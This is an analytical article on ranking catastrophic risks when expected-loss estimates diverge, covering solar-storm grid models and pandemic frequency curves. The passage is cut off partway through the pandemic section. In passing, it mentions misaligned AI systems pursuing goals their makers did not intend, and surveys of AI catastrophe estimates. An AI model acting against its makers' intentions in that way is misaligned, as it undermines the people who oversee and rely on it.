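# Prioritizing catastrophic risks when estimates of expected loss differ by orders of magnitude

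## Expected loss and why estimates of it diverge

Catastrophic-risk prioritization is the practice of dividing money and effort among rare events that could cause very large losses, such as severe solar storms, pandemics, large cyberattacks, and failures or misuse of AI systems. Most of the governments, insurers and charitable funders that do this start from an event's expected loss, which is its probability multiplied by the loss it would cause.

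A White House order told US agencies to build a National Risk Register, which would put numbers on natural and hostile threats to the country's infrastructure, and directed that those numbers inform federal budget priorities. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) repeats the aim of investing where returns are highest, though as of June 2026 the register had not yet appeared. This approach assumes that someone can supply the numbers, but published estimates for a single risk often differ tenfold, and some differ a hundredfold or more. That makes it unclear how to divide a budget among such risks.

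### Expected loss, scenario loss and the exceedance curve

Expected loss is the sum of each possible outcome's probability multiplied by its loss. The probabilities are usually yearly, so the result is in money per year.

An event that has a 1% chance of happening in any year and would cost $1 trillion has an expected loss of 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion a year. In any actual year, the loss is either zero or $1 trillion. Headlines tend to lead with the scenario loss, which is the loss if the event happens, here $1 trillion. Lloyd's (2023), the London insurance market, modelled a cyberattack on a major payments system and announced a potential loss of $3.5 trillion. The notes at the bottom of the same press release gave the expected loss as $140 billion.

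Most risks can turn out in more than one way, and then the sum has several terms. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021), an actuarial primer, works through a small hurricane example:

| Hurricane | Chance per year | Loss if it happens | Contribution to expected loss | Chance per year of a loss at least this large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category 5 | 0.3% | 15,000,000 | 45,000 | 0.3% |
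| Category 4 | 0.6% | 8,000,000 | 48,000 | 0.9% |
| Category 3 | 1.1% | 5,000,000 | 55,000 | 2.0% |
| Category 2 | 3.0% | 3,000,000 | 90,000 | 4.9% |
| Category 1 | 4.0% | 1,000,000 | 40,000 | 8.7% |

The contributions add up to an expected loss of 278,000 a year. The worst storms do fifteen times the damage of the mildest but add about the same amount to the total. Category 2 storms add the most.

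Plotting the last column against the size of the loss gives the exceedance curve, which shows the yearly probability of a loss at least as large as each size. The area under the curve equals the expected loss. Insurers often take the reciprocal of these probabilities and call it the return period, so a loss with a 2% yearly chance becomes a 1-in-50-year loss. That wording makes people think the loss is fifty years away. Latchman calculates in *Quantifying the Risk of Natural Catastrophes* that even a 1-in-100-year loss has a 9.6% chance of occurring within ten years.

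Two risks can have nearly the same average loss but very different worst years. Verisk, a company that sells catastrophe models, gives ten simulated years of losses for one group of buildings. Hurricanes do damage in eight of the ten years and cost $36 million a year on average. Earthquakes do damage in only two years, $250 million in one and $150 million in the other, for an average of $40 million a year. An owner with $100 million in reserve could cover the losses in every hurricane year but in neither earthquake year.

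Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the common definition of risk as "probability times consequence". They wanted the whole curve of probability against consequence, and then a family of such curves, since nobody knows exactly which one is right. Engineering courses still teach their definition. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, adds that an expected value is useful to someone who cares about average losses but insufficient for someone who is risk-averse and puts more weight on the extremes.

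Some risks have a heavy tail, meaning very large losses are common enough to account for much of the average. Cyber losses seem to fit this pattern. A tally in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, puts the recorded cost of cyber catastrophes at $310 billion, or $12.4 billion a year. Nearly $120 billion of that fell in 2003, and without that year the yearly average drops by about a third. For the heaviest tails, the average may not be finite.

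Heavy tails make short records unreliable. If no big earthquake struck while people were keeping records, the historical average will probably be far below the true one, as Verisk points out. Excluding extreme cases can also lower the estimate sharply. In the earthquake example, removing the worst year reduces the average from $40 million to about $17 million over the remaining nine years. The White House strategy's call for "realistic assessments rather than extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios" sounds sensible, but it could have the same effect.

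### How a hundredfold gap arises

Expected loss is a product, so disagreements about its factors multiply. In the earlier example, an event with a 1% yearly chance and a $1 trillion cost has an expected loss of $10 billion a year. A second analyst might put the chance at 0.1% and the cost at $100 billion. Each of her numbers is ten times lower, which is not a large difference for an event that nobody alive has seen, but her expected loss is $100 million a year, a hundred times lower. Four threefold disagreements about separate factors, all in the same direction, would make two estimates differ by a factor of 81.

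Disagreements about probability and size of loss can also cancel out. A third analyst who estimates a 0.1% annual chance of a $10 trillion loss gets an expected loss of $10 billion a year, the same as the first analyst, though the two disagree about both inputs. So matching expected losses are weak evidence that two analysts see the risk the same way.

Estimates of expected loss diverge because they differ in the probability of the event, the severity assumed, what counts as a loss, the speed of recovery, and who gathered the figures and how.

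Probability is hardest to estimate for risks with no past cases. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in rounds and found that their middle estimates of harm clustered around "substantial", while they disagreed sharply about how likely the catastrophic outcomes were. Cybercrime has precedents, but risks such as misaligned AI systems, whose goals differ from what their makers intended, have no past cases from which to set a base rate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports that few methods exist for assigning probabilities to such scenarios.

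Severity estimates vary because the same word can describe events of very different sizes. Lloyd's (2024) modelled a hypothetical pandemic at three levels of severity, and the global loss over five years ranged from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion. Two people estimating the loss from "a pandemic" may therefore differ by a factor of nearly six simply because they have different severities in mind.

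Estimates also differ in which losses they count. The National Research Council's *The Impacts of Natural Disasters* (1999) separates direct losses, meaning physical destruction, from indirect losses such as temporary unemployment and interrupted business. Insurers usually count only the losses they cover. According to Blong's *Four Global Catastrophic Risks* (2021), insured losses averaged 48% of economic losses across more than 90 catastrophes from 2015 to 2017, but ranged from 1.5% to 82.5%. The catastrophe models that Latchman describes leave out deaths, an omission that matters little for a hailstorm and a great deal for a pandemic.

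Most of the cost of a long disruption builds up week by week, so estimates depend on how quickly recovery is assumed to happen. An earlier Lloyd's study of solar storms, which Insurance Journal's *Lloyd's Report Highlights Solar Storm Threat as Emerging Risk* (2013) summarizes, considered power cuts lasting from several weeks to two years, and its cost range was correspondingly wide. Some economists estimate the cost of a blackout from input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. Simpler models based on these tables hold those purchases fixed, so firms never find another supplier or catch up on lost work. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods* (2025) compares several such models and recommends treating their totals as an upper bound when they leave out recovery and changes in behaviour.

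Finally, estimates depend on who produces them, from which records, and often for what purpose. In its release on the payments attack, Lloyd's notes that more than a fifth of the world's cyber insurance premium goes through its market and describes the growth in cyber insurance it hopes to support. That doesn't make its $3.5 trillion estimate wrong, and Lloyd's says elsewhere that the cost and frequency of a global cyberattack are difficult to model. But a seller of insurance has little reason to look for a smaller number. Public records alone don't solve the problem. In 1999 the National Research Council found no official system of disaster accounting in the United States, so its own list of the costliest disasters had to draw on separate studies with different methods.

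### Different quantities and rival estimates

The Council's figures for the loss from Hurricane Andrew, which hit Florida in 1992, include $30 billion and $15.5 billion. The first is an estimate of the losses and the second is the insurance claims paid, so both can be right. Their average, about $23 billion, is not a useful estimate of either quantity.

Suppose two analysts consider the same event in the same year and count the same losses, but one puts the chance of the event at 1% and the other at 0.1%. They can't both be right, and only evidence about the event will help settle the disagreement.

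Two estimates of expected loss can be far apart because they cover different things or because they disagree about the same thing. An analyst can tell these cases apart by restating both figures for the same period, territory and list of losses, then checking how much of the gap remains.

Estimates of expected loss can differ simply because the period a probability covers is unclear. Lloyd's introduces the probabilities in its cyber scenario as the chance of an attack in the next five years, but then describes the mildest case as "3.32% (1 in 30-year)", which is the chance of a 1-in-30-year event in a single year. The expected loss of $140 billion is therefore $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, and $140 billion a year if they cover one. Anyone who compares the figure with another yearly estimate could find a fivefold disagreement caused only by the unclear labeling.

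Other gaps are harder to resolve this way. In Berkshire Hathaway's 2017 annual report, Warren Buffett, whose company sells a great deal of insurance, put the yearly chance of an American catastrophe with $400 billion or more of insured losses at about 2%. Vijay Padmanabhan of the modelling firm AIR ran the firm's models on the same question and got between 0.01% and 0.1%, which is 20 to 200 times lower. Blong, who compares the two estimates, suspects they may cover different losses, since AIR leaves out life insurance and Buffett did not say whether he included it. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to explain even a factor of 20, so some real disagreement about the chance of such a loss probably remains. Buffett acknowledged that no one knows the correct probability.

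Estimates of human extinction from AI have the same problem, but more severely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) notes that these estimates may differ because they concern different circumstances and make different assumptions about safeguards, misuse and the ability of institutions to recover. A probability with no time horizon can't contradict another one. Even two people who agreed on the probability would have to decide how much value would be lost with humanity's future before either could calculate an expected loss, and that is a question about values that can't be answered from incident records.

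### What the spread does to a ranking

Budgets depend on how hazards rank as much as on the size of their losses, and the ranking can change with the way losses are measured. By reported losses, the four costliest American disasters on the National Research Council's list were the Northridge earthquake of 1994, the 1988 drought, Hurricane Andrew and the 1993 Midwest floods. By insurance claims, Andrew ranks first and Northridge second, while the drought and the floods drop out of the top ten because most of their losses were uninsured or indirect. An official who ranked hazards by claims would therefore conclude that drought is a minor hazard.

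The divergence is worse for estimates of future losses. Lloyd's used the same partner, the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, and broadly the same method to estimate expected losses of $396 billion for a pandemic, $140 billion for a cyberattack on payment systems and $17 billion for a solar storm. Tripling the cyber figure would rank it above the pandemic, and dividing it by ten would rank it below the solar storm. Estimates of a single risk commonly differ by that much, so the spread within one risk can easily exceed the gap between risks.

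Using the same method for all three estimates helps because an error that inflates them equally doesn't change their order. Comparing one team's pandemic estimate with another team's cyber estimate removes that protection. But a shared method can also bias the comparison. Lloyd's measures losses in GDP, the value of what an economy produces, so it counts deaths only through lost output. This lowers the estimated loss from pandemics relative to the other two risks.

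One safeguard is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the assumptions and checking whether the ranking holds. GAO's *Disaster Risk* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, found that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had not done this consistently for its National Risk Index, which scores American communities by their exposure to natural hazards. GAO recommended that FEMA run these checks and publish the results whenever it significantly changes the index. The Department of Homeland Security, FEMA's parent, declined, saying it plans no further regular updates to the data. Communities can still use the scores for planning, but they won't know which scores depend on a choice of method.

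## Scenario models: the cost of a severe solar storm

The strongest solar storm on record struck in 1859, when the main electrical network it could disturb was the telegraph. Nothing as large has hit a modern power grid, so researchers estimate the cost by assuming a storm of a given size and working out the damage step by step. Their estimates run from about $2 billion a day for the United States to $9.1 trillion for the world over five years. Some of that range exists because the estimates cover different periods and areas. Most of the rest comes from differing estimates of how many people would lose power and for how long.

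### From the Sun to lost output

A severe storm starts with a coronal mass ejection, in which the Sun throws out billions of tonnes of charged particles along with their magnetic field. The cloud reaches Earth in one to four days. If its field points south, opposite to Earth's, energy enters Earth's field and makes it fluctuate. Physicists often measure a storm's strength with the Dst index, which is more negative for stronger storms. The storm of March 1989, which blacked out Quebec, reached about −589 nanotesla (nT). Estimates for the 1859 Carrington Event run from −850 to −1,760 nT.

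The effect of a solar storm on a power grid depends on how fast the magnetic field changes. A changing magnetic field induces an electric field in the ground, measured in volts per kilometre, which drives current through long transmission lines and the earthed transformers at their ends. This geomagnetically induced current (GIC) is nearly direct current. In a transformer designed for alternating current, it saturates the iron core for half of every cycle, which overheats the transformer, distorts the supply and consumes the reactive power that the grid needs to hold its voltage. Transformers may burn out, or the voltage may collapse and the grid shut down.

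The remaining steps are economic, and a crude formula captures them:

loss = people without power × output lost per person per day × days without power × knock-on multiplier

### Burnt-out transformers or a tripped grid

Engineers disagree about which of those two failures to expect, according to Oughton, Skelton and colleagues (2017) in *Quantifying the daily economic impact of extreme space weather*. Some think the voltage would collapse early, the grid would switch itself off before much equipment overheated, and operators would restore power within hours or days. Others think transformers would be damaged before the collapse, or outside the area that collapsed. In that case the blackout could last for months, because replacement transformers are custom-built and take 5 to 16 months to arrive.

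*The Economic Impact of Critical National Infrastructure Failure Due to Space Weather* (Oughton, 2021) reviews the earliest cost estimates, which show the effect of this disagreement. In 1990 Barnes and Dyke, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, assumed that a storm would black out most of the northeastern United States and that everyone would have power again after 48 hours. They multiplied the undelivered electricity by its value to customers, between $1.87 and $3.33 per kilowatt-hour, and got $3 billion to $6 billion. In 2008 the engineer John Kappenman estimated that a long, widespread blackout would cost $1 trillion to $2 trillion in the first year, with full recovery taking 4 to 10 years.

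The larger figure became better known, although Oughton found little published evidence for it. The US Department of Homeland Security asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether Kappenman's worst case was plausible, in which a storm destroys more than 300 extra-high-voltage transformers and leaves 130 million people without power for years. JASON agreed in 2011 that the grid was vulnerable but was not convinced by the scenario. Kappenman's data and algorithms were proprietary, so JASON couldn't check them. He had extrapolated failure rates from small samples, and grids in Quebec and Finland had taken high currents without catastrophic damage.

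Edward Oughton later led three studies. Their estimates of the total daily cost to the United States differ twentyfold, and because he led all three, the gap can't be due to a difference in temperament between analysts.

The first, *Helios Solar Storm Scenario* (Oughton, Copic and colleagues, 2016), was a stress test for insurers. It modeled three versions of a Carrington-sized storm to cover both camps. The researchers scored each US state's risk from its magnetic latitude and the conductivity of its rock, then used the score to distribute the state's transformers across five levels of damage, from unaffected to destroyed. Experts supplied the repair times.

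- In the mildest version, a quarter of the country's 2,339 extra-high-voltage transformers trip and 5% suffer damage. Ninety million people lose power, but only 14 million are still without it on the fourth day. Firms in the blackout lose $217 billion of output.
- In the middle version, a third trip and about 17% suffer damage. The blackout reaches 145 million people and the direct loss is $701 billion.
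- The harshest version keeps that damage and slows the repairs. A tripped transformer takes 10 days to return instead of 3, and a destroyed one without a spare takes a year instead of eight months. The direct loss is $1,232 billion.

So the heavier damage multiplies the loss by 3.2, and the slower repairs multiply it by another 1.8. Neither change involves a stronger storm.

The 2017 paper by Oughton and colleagues calculates the loss for a single day and does not estimate how long the blackout would last. It considers four bands of magnetic latitude where the storm's currents might flow, and assumes that every state with its centre of population inside a band loses all power and all output. A blackout in the narrow northern band affects 8% of Americans and costs the country $6.2 billion a day. If the band is five degrees further south, it includes New York, Illinois and Pennsylvania, and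 the blackout affects 44% of the population and costs $37.7 billion a day. With a band wide enough to black out 66% of the population, the daily cost is $41.5 billion.

Oughton, Bor and colleagues (2024), in *Major Space Weather Risks Identified via Coupled Physics-Engineering-Economic Modeling*, calculated the blackout instead of assuming one. They took magnetic records of storms since 1985, converted them into ground electric fields using surveys of how the rock conducts, and fitted a statistical curve to the peaks at each site. This gives a peak of about 25 volts per kilometre for a storm expected once in 100 years and 32 for one expected once in 250. They then calculated the resulting currents across a map of 10,464 substations and 16,256 transmission lines. Because utilities keep the details of their transformers private, the team repeatedly drew types, ages and earthing at random to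 estimate how often each substation would fail.

In the preprint, the 250-year storm cuts power to about 5.7 million people and costs $2.04 billion a day, with a 95% interval of $1.86 billion to $2.22 billion. The 100-year storm costs $1.45 billion a day. The version published in the journal AGU Advances has lower costs of $1.81 billion and $1.22 billion a day, according to a September 2026 report in Eos, the American Geophysical Union's magazine. Both fall outside the preprint's 95% intervals, which reflect only uncertainty in the model's inputs and so are a poor guide to how far the estimates might move.

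The gap between $41.5 billion and $2.04 billion comes from the engineering estimates of how many people are blacked out. In the 2017 model's wide-band scenario, about 210 million people lose power, 37 times as many as in the later model. The daily loss per person without power is higher in the later model, at roughly $360 against $200, partly because it uses more recent prices.

The two figures may both be right as bounds. Oughton and colleagues call the 2017 results an upper bound because those results assume a total blackout and a total loss of output inside the band. They call the later results a lower bound because the model counts only overheated transformers and leaves out voltage collapse, which caused Quebec's blackout. The lower-bound label is less certain than the upper-bound one, because the later model also assumes that every site experiences its own worst field at the same moment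 and that operators can't reroute power, and both assumptions raise the estimate.

| Estimate | People without power | Time to restore | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes and Dyke, 1990 | Most of the US Northeast | 2 days | $3–6 billion |
| Kappenman, 2008 | Up to 130 million | 4–10 years | $1–2 trillion in the first year |
| Lloyd's, 2013 | 20–40 million | 16 days to 2 years | $0.6–2.6 trillion |
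| Oughton and colleagues, Helios | 90–145 million | 6–12 months for the last customers | $0.2–1.2 trillion direct |
| Oughton and colleagues, 2017 | 8–66% of Americans | One day only | $6.2–41.5 billion a day |
| Oughton and colleagues, preprint | 4.1–5.7 million | Not modelled | $1.45–2.04 billion a day |

In another model, months-long blackouts are very rare. *Global transformer overheating from geomagnetic storms* (2024) estimates that a 1-in-10,000-year storm would leave about 1% of people in Europe and North America without power for months to years. The estimate assumes 33% spare transformer capacity everywhere. The Helios team counted 222 spares for its 2,339 American transformers, or about 9%. If the 33% and 9% figures measure the same thing, the 1% estimate is probably too low for the United States.

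### Knock-on losses and recovery

A car factory without power stops buying steel and stops delivering cars, so firms far outside the blackout lose business too. Most of these studies estimate such losses with the input-output tables described earlier. The standard equation is x = (I − A)⁻¹y, where x is the total output required, I is the identity matrix, A is how much each industry needs from every other per dollar of output, and y is what final customers buy from each industry.

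Suppose a dollar of cars needs 30 cents of steel and a dollar of steel needs 20 cents of vehicles. If customers spend $100 less on cars, car output falls by $106 and steel output by $32. Car output falls by the extra $6 because steelmakers need fewer vehicles. A second equation uses sales shares instead of purchase shares to trace the shortage forward to the factory's customers.

Across the four bands of the 2017 study, the direct loss, inside the blackout zone, averages 49% of the total. Another 39% falls elsewhere in the United States and 12% abroad. Oughton and colleagues conclude that a cost-benefit study counting only the blackout zone misses half the loss. That follows if the model's multiplier from direct to total loss is right, but it seems too large. In the model, blacking out 44% of Americans removes 91% of the country's daily output. Blacking out 66% removes all of it, even though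 the other third of the country still has electricity, and the loss would have been higher still if the team hadn't capped it at daily GDP.

The 2003 blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario, which was not caused by a solar storm, provides a rough check on the model. It cut power to 50 million people and cost an estimated $4 billion to $10 billion, or $80 to $200 a person for the whole event. The model's estimate for the 44% band is about $270 a person for one day. Inflation explains some of the difference, and many people in 2003 had power back quickly, but the comparison still suggests that the model overstates the loss.

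In Helios, Oughton and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the same three blackouts through two kinds of economic model. One is a static input-output calculation. The other is a dynamic forecasting model of the world economy from Oxford Economics, in which spending rebounds when the power returns, central banks change interest rates and buyers switch suppliers. They used the dynamic model to estimate GDP lost over five years.

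| Helios version | Static loss, world | Dynamic loss, world | Dynamic loss, US only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest | $474 billion | $141 billion | $136 billion |
| Middle | $1,532 billion | $576 billion | $320 billion |
| Harshest | $2,693 billion | $1,067 billion | $613 billion |

The dynamic losses are 2.5 to 3.4 times smaller than the static ones. In the mildest version, China, Japan, Russia and Brazil even gain slightly, perhaps because they pick up American orders. Recovery explains only part of the reduction, because the team also started the dynamic model with a smaller shock. For the static calculation they assumed that a 5% blackout cuts output by 5%, while for the dynamic one they halved the shock to consumption, investment and productive capacity.

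In their results table, Oughton and colleagues list $1,067 billion as the worldwide loss at the upper end of the dynamic range. People often quote the range as $140 billion to $613 billion worldwide because the paper's summary does, but $613 billion is the American loss.

The preprint cites a study of Europe by Eastwood and colleagues for a direct loss of €9.3 billion and an international spillover of €787 billion to €1,108 billion. The spillover figure is also suspect, because it is about a hundred times the direct loss, and the 2017 study found about a quarter. If the figure is really in millions, the spillover is 8% to 12% of the direct loss, which seems much more likely.

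### The trillions in the Lloyd's scenario

The largest recent figures come from a solar storm scenario that Lloyd's published in March 2025 with the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, which also produced Helios. The loss over five years is $1.2 trillion at the lowest of three severity levels and $9.1 trillion at the highest, with a probability-weighted average of $2.4 trillion. The lowest and highest losses are each about 8.5 times the corresponding figures in the dynamic Helios range.

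Geography accounts for some of the difference. In Helios, only the United States is blacked out, and other countries are affected through trade. The Lloyd's storm hits every region, and North America bears $755 billion of the $2.4 trillion, a little under a third. Lloyd's also counts damage to satellites, radio and navigation, which grid models leave out. There is a case for including it, because the UK Science and Technology Facilities Council's *Summary of space weather worst-case environments* (2026) warns that a storm's effects tend to arrive close together.

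Even so, the Lloyd's loss for North America alone exceeds the worst American loss in Helios, although the Lloyd's disruption is much shorter. *Shining a light on solar storms*, the Lloyd's report, describes less than a week of disruption at the lowest level and several weeks at the highest, whereas some customers in Helios wait a year for power. The lowest level involves satellite errors, radio blackouts and some low-level electrical interference, yet its loss is $1.2 trillion, more than three days of world output. It's hard to see how those effects could add up to that much, and the vulnerability assessment behind the figure relies on expert judgement, with no calculation of grid currents.

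### How likely the storm is

Dividing the $17 billion expected loss by the average loss of $2.4 trillion gives the probability Lloyd's used, about 0.7%. As in the cyber scenario, the period it covers is unclear. The glossary in the Lloyd's methodology notes defines probability as the likelihood of the scenario in the next five years, which makes this a 1-in-700-year event with an expected loss of $3.4 billion a year. But the glossary also lists "average annual loss" as another name for expected loss, which would mean the event happens about once in 140 years and the expected loss is $17 billion a year. Lloyd's probably meant the five-year period, since the definition of probability is more explicit.

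Published frequencies for a storm like that of 1859 are higher, and the Helios report cites two. Riley (2012) estimated a 12% chance per decade, or about once in 78 years. Love and colleagues (2015) estimated 1.13 storms per century, or once in 88 years, with a range from 0.42 to 2.41 per century. The Lloyd's probability falls inside that range if it is annual, but is about a third of the lower end if it covers five years. Both studies set the threshold at −850 nT, the weakest estimate of the 1859 storm. If that storm was closer to −1,760 nT, storms as strong would be much rarer.

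The mismatch is worse at the bottom of the scale, where Lloyd's matches its lowest level to the 1989 storm. At least three storms of that size or larger have hit Earth since 1859 (in 1859, 1921 and 1989), or about one every 55 years. That rate implies a much higher chance of another than the 0.7% in five years that Lloyd's gives. The Lloyd's probability makes sense only as the chance of a storm that also does trillions of dollars of damage, in which case the 1989 storm is a poor label for the lowest level.

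Combining these probabilities with the scenario losses gives a wide range of expected losses for one hazard:

| Scenario loss, world | Yearly probability | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's average, $2.4 trillion | 0.14% (Lloyd's, five-year reading) | $3.4 billion |
| Lloyd's average, $2.4 trillion | 0.7% (Lloyd's, annual reading) | $17 billion |
| Lloyd's average, $2.4 trillion | 1.13% (Love and colleagues) | $27 billion |
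| Helios harshest, $1,067 billion | 1.13% | $12 billion |
| Helios mildest, $141 billion | 1.13% | $1.6 billion |

The preprint model gives no total loss, but it pairs daily losses with probabilities, which provides a short stretch of an exceedance curve. The daily loss is $1.45 billion at a 1% yearly chance and $2.04 billion at a 0.4% (1-in-250-year) chance. If all rarer storms are counted at the 250-year loss, the area under the curve is about $18 million a year for each day the outage lasts, or roughly $260 million a year for the United States with a two-week outage. North America's share of the Lloyd's average, at Love's frequency, is $8.5 billion a year, which is still about thirty times higher after matching the probability and, roughly, the territory.

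### What the storms of 1989 and 2024 can check

The 1989 storm is the best evidence on how a grid fails. Harmonics from saturated transformers tripped seven devices that supplied reactive power, the voltage collapsed, and six million people lost electricity for about nine hours. Equipment damage cost $6.5 million, and the utility's total cost was $13.2 million. Lloyd's puts the cost, including lost revenue elsewhere, at hundreds of millions of dollars. This fits the view of the camp that expects short blackouts. The other camp can point to the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey, where the same storm damaged a transformer without causing a blackout. A spare happened to be available, but without one the plant could have stayed closed for up to a year.

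The cost of the 1989 storm rules out a trillion-dollar loss from a repeat on the same grid. Schulte in den Bäumen and colleagues (2014) modelled a similar storm and estimated a worldwide loss of $3.4 trillion, thousands of times the actual cost, because they assumed the whole grid in every country under the storm would be down for months. The world depends more on electricity and satellites than in 1989, but surely not thousands of times more.

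The 1989 storm can't show what would happen at higher intensities. During that storm, the magnetic field over North America changed by 300 to 600 nT a minute, and extrapolations put the 1-in-100-year extreme at 1,000 to 4,000 nT a minute. Transformers may withstand changes up to some threshold and fail in large numbers above it, but nobody has observed where that threshold lies.

The storm of May 2024 was the strongest since 1989 by the Dst index, and it was measured with far better instruments. Oughton and colleagues compared their simulated currents with measurements from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large US utility. The correlation ranged from 0.02 to 0.70 across sites. Prediction efficiency, which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than guessing the average, ranged from −15.86 to 0.48. The model did best on the slow variations that heat transformers most. The comparison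 modestly supports the steps up to the current in the wires, but it does not test the later ones, from transformer failure to lost output.

It is also unclear how rare the 2024 storm was. *GIC-Related Observations During the May 2024 Geomagnetic Storm in the United States* (2025) cites an analysis that rates it as a 1-in-12.5-year event by magnitude and a 1-in-41-year event by duration. The preprint puts the storm's ground electric field between the 50-year and 100-year levels. A "250-year storm" therefore means something different in each study, and the preprint's version is extrapolated from only 39 years of data.

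The 2024 storm's effects were mild partly because of preparation. New Zealand's grid operator switched off some circuits as a precaution and kept the power on. Elsewhere, reported problems included tractors going off course when their GPS failed. According to the US Geological Survey (USGS), a storm in November 2025 had even milder effects, causing a 30-minute radio blackout across three continents and delaying a rocket launch.

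Smaller storms have a measurable cost that the scenario models leave out. Schrijver and colleagues (2014) examined 11,242 North American insurance claims for equipment loss and interrupted business from 2000 to 2010. Claims were about 20% more frequent on the 5% of days with the most magnetic activity. The researchers estimated that magnetic activity adds about 500 claims a year, mostly from firms unaware that the Sun was involved.

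### Uses of a loss without a probability

Helios gives no probability for its three versions, and Oughton and colleagues call it a stress test, not a prediction, but insurers can still use it. Its estimates of insured losses in the United States range from $55 billion to $334 billion. More than 90% of that is compensation for firms that lost power, and about 1% is damage to transmission transformers. An insurer worried about solar storms should therefore check its business-interruption policies before its utility clients, whether such a storm comes once a century or once a millennium. In 2015 the Bank of England similarly asked British insurers to test whether they could survive such a storm.

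Comparing the three versions shows that, within the model, preventing transformer damage reduces the loss most, followed by faster repair. But a grid planner can't use Helios alone to decide whether solar storms deserve more money than pandemics. That decision also requires a yearly probability, and published estimates for a Carrington-sized storm give the chance of a storm that strong, without accounting for whether transformers would survive it.

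## Historical records and simulation: the yearly cost of pandemics

Pandemics recur often enough for researchers to estimate their frequency from past deaths, which nobody can do for a solar storm that destroys a modern grid. Published estimates of the expected yearly loss still range from about $60 billion to $2.1 trillion, and estimates of expected deaths imply between about 240,000 and 2.5 million a year. The dollar estimates differ mainly because only some analysts assign a dollar value to deaths, while the death estimates differ mainly because analysts disagree about how often severe pandemics will occur.

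### Fitting a frequency curve to past epidemics

The crudest method is to count past pandemics and multiply their yearly frequency by an average cost. The Commission on a Global Health Risk Framework, an international panel set up with the US National Academy of Medicine, did roughly this. In *Modeling the Economic Threat of Pandemics*, El Turabi and Saynisch (2016) counted three influenza pandemics in the twentieth century and assumed a 3% chance of another each year, regardless of earlier years. Using costs from World Bank work, they estimated an expected loss of more than $60 billion a year, or about $2 trillion per pandemic. They did not put a monetary value on deaths. COVID-19 arrived four years later and cost about $13.8 trillion in lost output, nearly seven times their average.

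In *Pandemic risk*, Fan, Jamison and Summers (2018) estimated yearly influenza deaths from an exceedance curve instead of an average pandemic. For moderate pandemics they used records since the 1700s, which include six that each killed between 0.03% and 0.08% of the world's population, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. For severe ones they used an insurance-industry model in which the yearly chance of a pandemic like 1918's is 0.5% to 1%. The area under the curve is an average of 720,000 deaths a year, although most years have no pandemic. Severe pandemics account for about 95% of those deaths.

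*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) covers 395 epidemics of many diseases from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have usable death counts. It defines an epidemic's intensity as deaths per year per thousand people in the world. The data stop at 1945 because vaccines and effective treatments cut many later epidemics short. A single curve fits the intensities across almost four orders of magnitude. Its tail exponent is 0.71, so the probability of an epidemic falls slowly as intensity rises.

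Marani and colleagues kept the shape of that curve fixed but let the number of epidemics per year change over time. If one epidemic has probability P of staying below some intensity, then all n epidemics in a year stay below it with probability Pⁿ. Averaging Pⁿ over the years from 2000 to 2019 gives the present chance that a year's epidemics all stay below that intensity. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan build on this work in *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics* (2023). They count seven years in that window with a detectable epidemic and 13 without. On their version of the curve, about 2.7% of epidemics are as intense as COVID-19, so the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 7/20 × 2.7%, a little under 1%, or once in 105 years. Marani and colleagues estimate once in 129 years for COVID-19 and once in 877 for the influenza of 1918.

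The last two figures are corrected. Marani and colleagues originally published 59 and 400 years, then revised them in *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). The corrected 877 years lies far outside the original 95% interval of 332 to 489. The researchers calculated that interval by varying the historical death tolls by up to 50% either way, so it didn't account for a calculation error or for the uncertainty in estimating the present-day rate from seven epidemics. Seven events in 20 years are statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from 40% of the observed rate to double it.

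The corrected paper also gives a 17% chance of seeing an extreme pandemic in a 100-year lifetime. This figure is for an epidemic eight times as intense as COVID-19, to allow for what the virus might have done without lockdowns and contact tracing. An epidemic only as intense as COVID-19 was has a 1-in-129 yearly chance, which implies about 54% over a century.

### Simulating 100,000 versions of next year

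Four centuries of records contain few severe pandemics, so catastrophe modellers add simulated ones. For *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues drew features such as a pathogen's infectiousness and lethality at random from distributions based on past outbreaks. They then simulated each outbreak's spread through a model of population and travel, in which vaccines, public health measures and each country's preparedness slowed it down. Repeating this gave 100,000 versions of the next year, containing millions of outbreaks.

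In the simulations, respiratory pandemics kill an average of 2.5 million people a year, 1.6 million from influenza and 890,000 from new coronaviruses. Ordinary lower respiratory infections kill about as many each year, but pandemic deaths are concentrated in a few large outbreaks, with 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks causing 68% of the deaths. An event with a 10% yearly chance kills about 1,400 people, while one with a 5% chance kills 5.6 million, one with a 2% chance kills 35 million, and one with a 1% chance kills 68 million.

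Madhav and colleagues conclude that an event as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2% to 3% yearly chance, so it should not count as a once-in-a-century event. But their table gives a 4.2% chance of at least 10 million deaths and a 2.6% chance of at least 25 million. They therefore seem to be treating COVID-19 as an event of roughly 20 to 35 million deaths, well above the 6.5 million reported deaths they cite. With their estimate of 11 to 12 million direct deaths in 2020 and 2021, the chance would be about 4%.

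The model is hard to check from outside. Its code is proprietary, and most of the team have worked for Ginkgo Bioworks, which ran the simulations. The researchers calculated how much the average varies between samples of simulated years, but did not publish the range because it was narrow enough to suggest false precision. The larger uncertainty is in the distributions they drew from and in how people and governments would behave in a pandemic worse than any on record.

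### The estimates on one footing

Glennerster and colleagues turned the Marani curve into money by adding three losses:

- They valued each death at $1.3 million.
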